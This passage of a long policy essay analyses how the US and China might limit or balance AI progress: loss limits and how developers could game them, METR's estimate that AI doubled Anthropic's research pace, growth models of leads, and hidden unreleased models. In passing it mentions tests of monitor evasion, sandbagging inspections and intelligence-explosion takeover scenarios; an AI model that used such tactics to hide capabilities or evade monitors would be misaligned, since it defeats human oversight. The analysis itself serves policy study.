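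An overhang makes the commitment problem worse for rivals. The company or country with more unused methods would gain more by breaking the agreement, and the others could not see how much more. Thieves could also take the methods and use them at once. Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole them, the American companies would probably stop holding back. A loss limit leaves a somewhat smaller overhang than a limit on all capabilities would, because later training can continue, which uses up some of the potential gain. Larsen and colleagues would shrink the overhang further by restricting research on pretraining methods as well as large-model training. Such research is much harder to inspect, since a new method may begin as a small experiment.

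### The case for adopting it anyway

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would still accept the limit, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI down. They analyse a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They note that Pachocki himself named four difficulties: loss is hard to compare between companies, it is only weakly linked to tests that a developer can act on, progress also happens outside pretraining, and the floor is unknown. The floor is the lowest loss any model could reach, and it exists because some of what people write is unpredictable.

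The proposers respond to the overhang objection that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. For example, companies that move chips from research to serving customers can move them back. The proposers argue that delay is harmful overall only if the later jump loses more time than the limit gained, and that companies could lift the limit gradually to avoid a jump. They expect people to notice the worst attempts to game the limit, after which the companies could improve the rule. They see progress outside pretraining as a reason to add other limits, provided that this one does not take their place.

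This is a reasonable case for an experiment between companies that want to slow down, but a weaker one for a lasting limit, and Larsen and colleagues do not present it as a case for a lasting limit. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track other measures, such as scores on a capability index after all training is complete, results from tests of whether a model can evade monitors, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how involved people remain in it. A company would also wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model in its own capabilities research. Outside evaluators embedded in the company would check the results. Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to that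 of its own risk assessment teams, and ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators.

An index score taken after training would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, which makes it a clearly better measure than pretraining loss. Kaplan adds that a company could lower its score only by selling a worse product or by lying, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. But an index brings back the problems of choosing tests and weights, and it has wide margins of error. The parties would also have more to disagree about with several measures than with one number.

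### What two governments would need

OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same government. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman linking the proposal to the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to set safety standards. The United States and China, by contrast, have no authority above them that could write the test or settle a dispute about it. Pachocki did not name an adjudicator even for the companies, and governments would have to create one.

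They would also need a test set that neither controlled. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make one for the companies. Secrecy would matter more between governments, because a developer who knew the text could train a model to predict it badly without making the model worse at anything else. The governments could record a digital fingerprint of each model's weights and then draw the test from text published afterwards. Ivanov's test text was newer than the training data of every model in the study. The governments would still have to agree on the proportions of English, Chinese and computer code, since a model best predicts the kind of text it has seen most.

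Getting access to the models would be harder. To calculate the loss, an inspector needs the probabilities that a model produced before reinforcement learning, which a finished chatbot does not supply. Outsiders can get them when a developer publishes the weights of its pretrained model. Leading Chinese companies do this more often than American ones, so today the United States could check more Chinese models than China could check American ones. Neither could check unreleased models, and a limit that covered only released models would have missed one that Anthropic already had internally in August 2026. That model had a loss of 0.238, almost as low as that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model in December.

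Trade secrets complicate even friendly inspections. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see internal evidence and publish their main conclusions, but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory, or an American one in China, would have to read the same kind of material to catch gaming. Studying a rival's training code might teach an inspector how to build a better model, whereas START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how to build one.

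Kaplan's argument about lost customers is also weaker for governments. An army that commissions a model for its own use has no customers to lose, so it could show inspectors a deliberately weakened version and keep the better one.

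## AI that speeds up AI research: whether a small lead grows

Two countries could live with a small gap in capability if they expected it to stay small. The gap is less likely to stay small if AI has increasing returns, meaning that a country's present capability raises the rate of its further gains. A better model could help its developer build the next one sooner, while the rival works with weaker tools. In the Cold War, by contrast, owning more missiles did not help a country build new ones.

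### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

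The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

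Outsiders would have found the acceleration harder to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.) Scores from unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

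METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The arrival of reasoning models cannot easily explain the doubling either, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links them to an earlier acceleration, at about the time METR's baseline starts. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

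Anthropic's redactions cover the reasons for the 80% figure, key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace for the year. The doubling is therefore credible, but the estimate of how much of it is due to AI depends almost entirely on METR's judgement.

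*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number. Two governments that agreed to limit the speed of progress would face the same measurement problem whenever one came close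 to the limit.

### How much faster the researchers must work

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling research work. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Suppose chips and methods each contributed half of the earlier growth in effective compute. If growth from chips stays the same, growth from methods must triple for total growth to double.

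If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the doubling comes from AI, Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much. The requirement then rises because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's final guess is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

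This arithmetic partly supports both optimists and sceptics. If it is roughly right, AI has already multiplied the useful work of some of the world's best-paid researchers by ten. But this has only doubled the rate of progress, and doubling it again with the same chips would need far more labour.

When AI speeds up only some research tasks, the remaining tasks limit the overall gain. In a discussion of Thomas Kwa's post about Anthropic's coding gains, one reader considered researchers who spend half their time coding and half on work that cannot go any faster. Even instant coding would only double their output. If AI made the coding ten times as fast, they would finish a ten-hour job in five and a half hours, about 1.8 times as fast as before.

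### Two rivals six months apart

A simple equation shows when a small lead grows. Let A be a country's capability, measured as effective compute, and let it change over time like this:

dA/dt = kA^(1+β)

The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent β determines how the growth rate changes with capability. In percentage terms, a more capable country grows faster if β is positive and more slowly if β is negative. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one six months behind.

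If β is 0, the leader and the follower grow by the same percentage each month, so the ratio between them never changes. If A triples every year, the leader always has about 1.7 times the follower's capability.

If β is below 0, the ratio shrinks towards 1. With β = −1, capability grows by the same amount every month. A leader 12 months into the process has twice the capability of a follower six months in, but after 60 months the leader has only 1.1 times the follower's capability.

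If β is 1, each doubling of capability doubles the growth rate. The solution is A = 1/(k(T − t)), where t is time and T is a limit date at which A becomes infinite. The follower's limit date is six months after the leader's. When the leader has s months left, its capability is (s + 6)/s times the follower's. The table sets the leader's capability at 1 when it has 36 months left.

| Months before the leader's limit date | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio | Lag in months |
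|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 6 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 36 | 5.1 | 7 | 6 |

The lag is the same in every row, so two governments that had agreed to tolerate a six-month gap could check it each month and find no violation, even as the leader went from a 17% advantage to a sevenfold one. Measuring the lag in months avoids Lewis's objection to capability scales, but it misses this change.

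The ratio depends on the choice of scale. If military usefulness rose with the square of effective compute, a sevenfold lead in compute would be a 49-fold lead in usefulness. If it rose with the logarithm, the lead would look much smaller. The equation can therefore show that a gap is widening on a given scale, but not how much a sevenfold lead would help in a war.

No real country will reach infinite capability. The limit date follows from the assumption that β stays at 1 forever, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting 36 months before that date, the doublings take 18 months, nine months, four and a half months and so on, so infinitely many fit into 36 months. The sixth would take about 17 days, which is less time than a large training run. Experiments also need time and chips, and factories cannot speed up chip production every week. Growth must eventually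 fall below the curve, and it may do so before the last row of the table.

The follower's position depends on how the acceleration ends. If growth settles at a steady percentage, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays roughly where it was when the acceleration ended. If both countries instead reach a ceiling, the follower gets there six months after the leader and the gap closes, so the leader's large advantage lasts six months at most.

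### Whether the feedback is strong enough

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Suppose a developer's software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency needs 1.5 times as much research effort as the last, it takes three-quarters of the time, and β is about 0.4. If it needs 2.5 times as much effort, it takes 25% longer, and β is below 0. An explosion therefore requires the effort needed for each doubling to grow more slowly than the number of AI researchers.

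In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares historical growth in software efficiency with growth in the research effort needed to achieve it. It uses the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. Efficiency has probably grown faster, which implies a positive β once AI does all the research. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could lead to far better ones within months. However, the data come from human researchers with a growing supply of chips, while the conclusion is about AI researchers with a fixed supply. In his talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Tom Davidson considers three possible bottlenecks (diminishing returns, the need to retrain models from scratch, and expensive experiments) and judges none of them decisive.

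Ege Erdil, a researcher formerly at Epoch AI, is more sceptical, because he thinks research labour cannot easily replace experiments. The disagreement is largely about one term in Cotra's calculation. If progress rises with the square root of labour, and AI labour grows in proportion to A, then β can be at most 0.5, and any increase in the difficulty of new ideas lowers it further. If experiments strictly limit progress, extra labour stops helping and β falls to 0 until the developer gets more chips. Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but that is probably too high for a fixed stock of chips. With β = 0.5 and the same initial growth rate, the limit date in the table would be 72 months away rather than 36.

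METR's result is relevant to the dispute but does not settle it. In the equation, for any positive β, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the limit date. If the growth rate has doubled in 12 months, the time left must have halved, from 24 months to 12. Cotra similarly finds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, allows for more uncertainty and suggests a median of early 2028. He cites Greenblatt's observation that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, does not reach the present speed-up until about March 2027.

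But a one-off improvement would also produce a single doubling of the growth rate. AI coding tools might have made every researcher faster once, after which growth continues at the new, steady percentage. Even that would widen the capability gap between rivals who remain six months apart. If capability used to triple every year and each country's growth rate doubles in turn, the leader's capability rises from 1.7 times its rival's to 3 times, and the ratio then stays there.

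Evidence on bottlenecks would help distinguish the two possibilities. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This makes a positive β more likely than not for now, but the published evidence is not enough to estimate its size. The figures Anthropic redacted include those on algorithmic progress and bottlenecks, which would help a rival most in estimating β.

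### How followers catch up

Real rivals do not follow the same path. By the formula discussed earlier, a country with one-seventh of its rival's research compute would improve its software about 42% as fast. If the two started level with β = 1 and the leader was 24 months from its limit date, the follower would be 57 months from its own, so the lag would grow from zero to almost three years. Yet Chinese models have stayed only about seven months behind, which suggests that something else helps the follower keep up.

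Several things could keep a small lead from growing. Researchers publish methods, and some developers release open weights. Staff take knowledge with them when they change employers, and spies can steal methods or whole models. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is called distillation, and it needs only ordinary access to the stronger model. The weaker model learns from examples of good answers, so its developer doesn't have to discover how to produce them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead also accelerates the field.

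*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American AI companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. The size of the effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, and there is no good public estimate of that.

Catch-up adds a second term to the follower's equation. If B is the follower's capability, then

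dB/dt = kB^(1+β) + c(A − B)

where c is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. With β = 0 and equal k, any positive c eventually brings the ratio down to 1. If the leader also grows faster by its own efforts, the ratio settles at a fixed level. Suppose that the leader grows 10% a month and the follower would grow only 4% alone, but copying closes 6% of the gap each month. The ratio settles at 2. The follower then gets 4% growth from its own work and 6% from copying, and it stays about seven months behind. These numbers are chosen to match the observed lag, but they show how a country with far less compute could trail by a constant amount for years.

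With β = 1 and equal k, the ratio shrinks while c is larger than the growth rate the follower achieves alone, and grows once that rate exceeds c. Copying therefore works well at first but may fail later, because the leader gains more each month than the follower can absorb. The next table repeats the earlier case with three assumptions about copying.

| Months before the leader's limit date | No copying | Copying closes 5% of the gap a month | The same, but copying stops at 12 months |
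|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.18 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Even slow copying makes a large difference, mostly because it narrows the gap before the fast growth begins. By 12 months before the leader's limit date, the follower is only about a month and a half behind. If the leader then keeps all its models and methods secret, its final advantage is 2.5 instead of 1.8, still far below 7. Stealing a finished model would immediately bring the follower level in that model's abilities, although the follower would also need enough chips to run it.

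The leader thus has some control over how stable the balance is. Publishing its research and allowing access to its models keep the gap small, but they also give a rival abilities it could use in an attack. Secrecy keeps those abilities from the rival but lets the lead grow. A trailing government that sees the leader restricting publication and access has reason to expect its position to worsen, which is the condition for preventive war.

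### What a short delay does to a lead

Amodei's essay proposes slowing down without stopping, and Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In the AI Futures Project's model, such a delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

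The effect is small because staff and existing models keep finding better methods during the delay, so the new model starts late but benefits from those improvements. In the table without copying, moving the leader's whole path back by three days would reduce the ratio in the last row from 7 to 6.4, while stopping all its progress for six weeks would reduce it to 2.9. In both cases, rivals who watch for pauses in training would see a data centre that has not begun a large run.

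Amodei proposes a different measure, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The wait affects the feedback itself and applies to each new model instead of just one. Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They point out that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the one they were waiting for.

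These forecasts model events that have no precedent, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The comparison between the two kinds of delay is more reliable. If China kept up its own pace, losing three days would barely reduce a seven-month lead, but losing 126 days would remove more than half of it. American companies can therefore delay single training runs without much fear of being overtaken, but limits that substantially slow the feedback are much harder for one country to adopt alone.

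### From a lead to a decisive advantage

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one project dominate the world. Bostrom looked at past technology races, including those for nuclear weapons and satellites, and found that the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. Whether such a lead is enough for a decisive advantage depends on how long AI takes to climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period called the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish it before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

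The growth model supports this reasoning about speed, but a sevenfold lead in effective compute is not the same as domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists capabilities that might come with sole possession of very powerful AI, such as new kinds of weapons, devastating cyberattacks and highly effective influence campaigns. Some writers believe these could even overcome nuclear deterrence. A leader would need to use them before its rival caught up, and software, at least, can spread quickly enough to be used within a few months.

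Nuclear retaliation is the main reason to doubt that a small lead would bring a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, and Patell and Guest note that this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. If the rival had six missile submarines at sea and AI gave the leader a 90% chance of destroying each one before it fired, the chance of destroying all six would be 53%. At 99% for each, it would be 94%, leaving a 6% chance of losing several cities. The leader could not test such an attack in advance, and would also have to deal with mobile missiles on land. A lead of a few months therefore seems unlikely to be decisive against a large nuclear power, though it might be against a state without nuclear weapons.

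Rivals may fear that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, even if that is impossible. A government that puts the chance at a few percent, but expects it would end the state, could still think it worth preventing, for example by sabotaging the leader's projects. Rivals may also see a company's lead as its government's. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

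The leading country could promise restraint to reassure its rivals, but the promise becomes less credible as its power grows. Penalties for breaking the promise that look large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Its leaders may also change, or come to want domination once they could achieve it. Patell and Guest are still cautiously hopeful, because rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one against them. Rivals may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case American restraint would need to last only until they caught up.

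## Unreleased models and deployed systems: latent and fielded AI power

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that would use the model to look for flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. In the model's system card, a technical report, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

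Stanford HAI's estimate of a 2.7% American lead in March dates from those six weeks, so it was based on Claude Opus 4.6 although Anthropic already had a much stronger model. The estimate was right about public products but missed some of America's latent power. Latent power is capability a state could bring into use but has not, such as chips, methods and unreleased models, while fielded power is capability already in use in armed forces, agencies and the economy. Two governments that want a balance have to decide which kind of power to count.

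### Three models that nobody outside had seen

In December, Kaplan published scores for three models that Anthropic had built but not released. 凤凰网 gives the figures, which use the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Month in 2026 | Best Claude model released by then | Its score | Unreleased model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 |
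| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 |

The September model was already better than Fable 5.2, which customers got two months later. From June to November, the best released score rose by about 1.9 points a month, so the 6.9-point gap in November equalled about three and a half months of progress. A Chinese official who accepted the usual estimate of a seven-month lag could have been underestimating a true lag of more than ten months. The true lag would be shorter if Chinese companies were also holding back better models, but nobody has published comparable figures for them.

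A careful rival could have come close to guessing the 186.3 that Anthropic reported. In the LessWrong thread *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a reader calculated that a Claude Opus model that kept up the pace of recent releases would have scored about 185 by mid-November. This method works while progress is steady, but it would have failed in March, because Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend implied.

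Even tests of a released model may reveal only part of its strength. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. The public can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A foreign analyst who tested Fable's cyber skills would partly be measuring the safeguards.

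### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all already known. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer.

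The law firm Mayer Brown calls the Commerce Department's order unprecedented because the department had not previously treated remote access to a model as an export (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). On 26 June, the government let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

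A rival that judged American strength by the products on sale would have lowered its estimate on 13 June and raised it again on 1 July, though the models had not changed. It would also have had to guess at the government's motive. Withdrawing a model because it is unsafe looks the same from outside as keeping it for government agencies, and for a few days in late June only selected American organisations had Mythos 5.

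It would also be wrong to count everything an American company has built as American military power. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. The United States could probably compel a company to help in a war, but until it does, its armed forces may be unable to use some of the country's best models for the purposes that worry a rival most.

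### Nuclear latency

Governments have dealt for decades with states that could build nuclear weapons but have not. Analysts call this nuclear latency and usually measure it by how long the state would need to build a weapon. Japan is the standard example. It has advanced reactors, rockets that can reach orbit, and more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium stored in the country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that a first bomb takes about eight kilograms, so Japan has enough for roughly a thousand bombs. Estimates of how long it would need to build a usable weapon range from several months to several years.

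This delay makes Japan's position tolerable to its neighbours. IAEA inspectors monitor the plutonium, and Japan would have to divert some of it, shape it, and fit a warhead to a missile. China does not need to treat Japan as a nuclear power today, because it can expect some warning before Japan becomes one. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran applied the same idea through limits on centrifuges and uranium, which were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

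A finished AI model can be deployed with much less warning. If its weights fill two terabytes, copying them to another data centre over a link of ten gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes. The owner then needs chips to run the copies, but chips that were running experiments in the morning can run the new model by the evening, and satellite images would not show the change. When Anthropic first put Mythos Preview into wide use among its staff, the only new requirement was a 24-hour safety review.

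An unreleased model can also be useful to its developer, whereas stored plutonium does not help Japan design a better bomb. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's staff are already using the November model, so for AI research it counts as fielded power within the company, even though no customer or soldier has used it.

Most military uses need far more than a copy of the model's weights. An army has to connect the model to classified networks, convert decades of incompatible records into a form it can use, test it under realistic conditions, rewrite its own procedures, and teach officers when to trust the output. This can take years, and much of it leaves traces such as contracts, exercises and new training courses. A rival may therefore have years to notice that an army is adopting AI, but almost no warning that a cyber unit has a better model.

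### Does the frontier decide, or diffusion?

One view is that the best model matters most, because it can speed up its own adoption. It could write the software that joins old databases, run thousands of simulated exercises and tutor officers. If that cut a three-year programme to six months, a rival's head start in deployment would soon matter little. Amodei takes a strong form of this view. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead in AI would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

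Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects that the argument skips several steps. Somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to the war. He would ask whether a lead holds up outside a benchmark, whether its owner can deploy it at scale, and whether it will outlast the next model release. These are good questions, and most published comparisons of American and Chinese models leave all of them unanswered.

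The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a historical case for the importance of diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, reviewed in Wellisz's *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), argues that broad adoption of technologies such as electricity drives growth more than dominance of a few leading industries does. On this account, a country should worry less about inventing the best AI and more about training large numbers of engineers who can use it. Ding judges the United States better placed than China to build up those skills, but admits that such forecasts are speculative.

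Armies have had the same problem. *Engines of power*, which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, gives the example of Russia, whose forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904, during the war with Japan. But Russia's electrical industry was too weak for the country to exploit the wider electrification of warfare as Britain did.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, explains such cases with what he calls adoption capacity. A state's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much the armed forces have to reorganise. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganise around them. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine more than to any one weapon. If private companies drive its development, military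 uses could spread quickly and the first country to adopt them would gain little. Early adopters could gain much more if armies find commercial AI hard to adapt.

The historical cases are a seriously flawed guide to AI because AI might help people adopt it, whereas electricity could not help anyone rewire a factory. Ding's timescales of several decades may therefore be much too long. Project Glasswing is some evidence for the frontier view. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) counts more than 10,000 serious flaws that roughly 50 partners found with Mythos Preview in about two months. But VulnCheck's later review of Anthropic's public list found that repairs went far more slowly. The model had not yet sped up the work of the maintainers, who had to check each flaw and ship a fix.

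### Who is using AI more

The United States plausibly leads in AI models and China in adoption, but this is poorly documented. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes Chinese companies as more concerned with practical applications and American ones with artificial general intelligence. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027, but this does not show how many factories will use them well.

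China's factories give it a large base for deploying AI. They installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, more than half the world total and over eight times the American number. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and don't run anything like a frontier model, so the figure is better evidence of China's capacity to adopt AI in manufacturing than of actual adoption. American companies, however, have far more computing power to run models for customers, and in June Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

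Popular use is a weak guide to economic effect in either country. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that top its capability index. Until models meet it, a country gets the most from AI where people have learned to check and correct it, which supports Ding's emphasis on skills.

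There is even less evidence about the armed forces. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service that offers commercial chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff. Physical systems have come more slowly. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones by August 2025 but reportedly had only hundreds by then. In China, the state arms maker Norinco showed a self-driving military vehicle based on DeepSeek's models in early 2025, but a display is little evidence of how many units have such vehicles or can use them. The Chinese army last fought a major war in 1979, so even its own commanders must be unsure how well its new systems would work in combat.

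Chinese open models are easier to track. Gul reports that Xiaomi's MiMo series, which began in 2025, accounted within a year for nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June, and it was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. But OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and its customers are the most willing to switch to something cheaper.

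Foreign use of a Chinese model is also not the same as Chinese fielded power. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them on local chips, and Beijing cannot easily take them back or see how they are used. The influence is mostly commercial. A model that runs only on its developer's servers gives more control, as foreign customers of Fable 5 discovered on 12 June, but a government that saw this has good reason to prefer open weights.

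### A better model against five times as many units

Suppose country A has put its AI model into 100 military units and country B has put a weaker one into 500. If A's model adds three points of strength to each unit and B's adds one, A gains 300 points from AI and B gains 500. B is ahead in fielded AI strength, although any ranking of the models themselves would rank A first.

How long B stays ahead depends on how fast A can deploy. In the table, A's model stays three times as useful as B's, and B adds either no units or five a month.

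| Units A adds each month | Time to match B if B adds none | Time to match B if B adds five a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 months | 200 months |
| 10 | 7 months | 8 months |
| 50 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |

If A added two units a month, B's advantage would outlast several generations of weapons, and Ding and Horowitz would be right to look at adoption. At 50 a month, the advantage would barely outlast a crisis. The frontier view is that A's better model will itself increase A's pace. If the model doubled that pace from ten units a month to 20, A would catch up in under four months instead of eight.

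The example also assumes that strength adds up across units, which is reasonable for patrol drones but wrong for some other uses. Five times as many copies of Kimi K3 might have done no better in the tests on Chrome's software. On such tasks the better model wins, however few units have it. Even where strength does add up, A would lead overall if its model were more than five times as useful per unit as B's.

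Each government may therefore believe it is the stronger one, since A is comparing models and B is comparing units. This is the kind of disagreement Blainey feared. Agreement would not necessarily make them safe, however. If both accept that A will overtake B in eight months, B, as the declining state, has a reason to fight while it still leads.

### Freezing fielded power or latent power

A treaty could freeze the number of units with AI. Deployed forces are easier to inspect than laboratories, although a drone with an autonomous pilot may look the same as one without. But A could still improve its model under the freeze. Suppose A has 100 units and B has 500. If A made its model six times as useful as B's and installed it through a software update, A's 100 units would be worth 600 of B's, and A would overtake B without adding any. The launcher limits of the 1970s also capped numbers while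 leaving room to improve the weapons.

Negotiators could also freeze the software in each unit, if inspectors could check it. Laboratories would still accumulate better models, and a country that left the treaty could install them within days. AI companies would meanwhile sell new models to factories, banks and police forces, and an army could learn a good deal from their experience about how to use AI before it broke the limit.

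A freeze on latent power would address this, but the parties would first have to agree on what counts as a model. Anthropic saves snapshots at various points in training and also keeps a version without safeguards. If only finished models counted, developers would have a reason to leave them slightly unfinished, but counting every snapshot would cover thousands of files. A developer may also misjudge how capable its own models are. Anthropic admitted in the Mythos Preview system card that, late in testing, it had found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

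Outsiders may also not know that an unreleased model exists. They learned of Anthropic's August model in December, and only because the company chose to publish the model's score. The company's description of its measurements starts from the fact that the world can't see what happens inside AI laboratories. Evaluators inside a company can help, provided it shows them everything. An IAEA inspector can detect missing plutonium by weighing what is there, because the same kilogram can't be in two places. But model weights can be copied, so an inspector who seals one copy learns nothing about any others.

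## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence without parity

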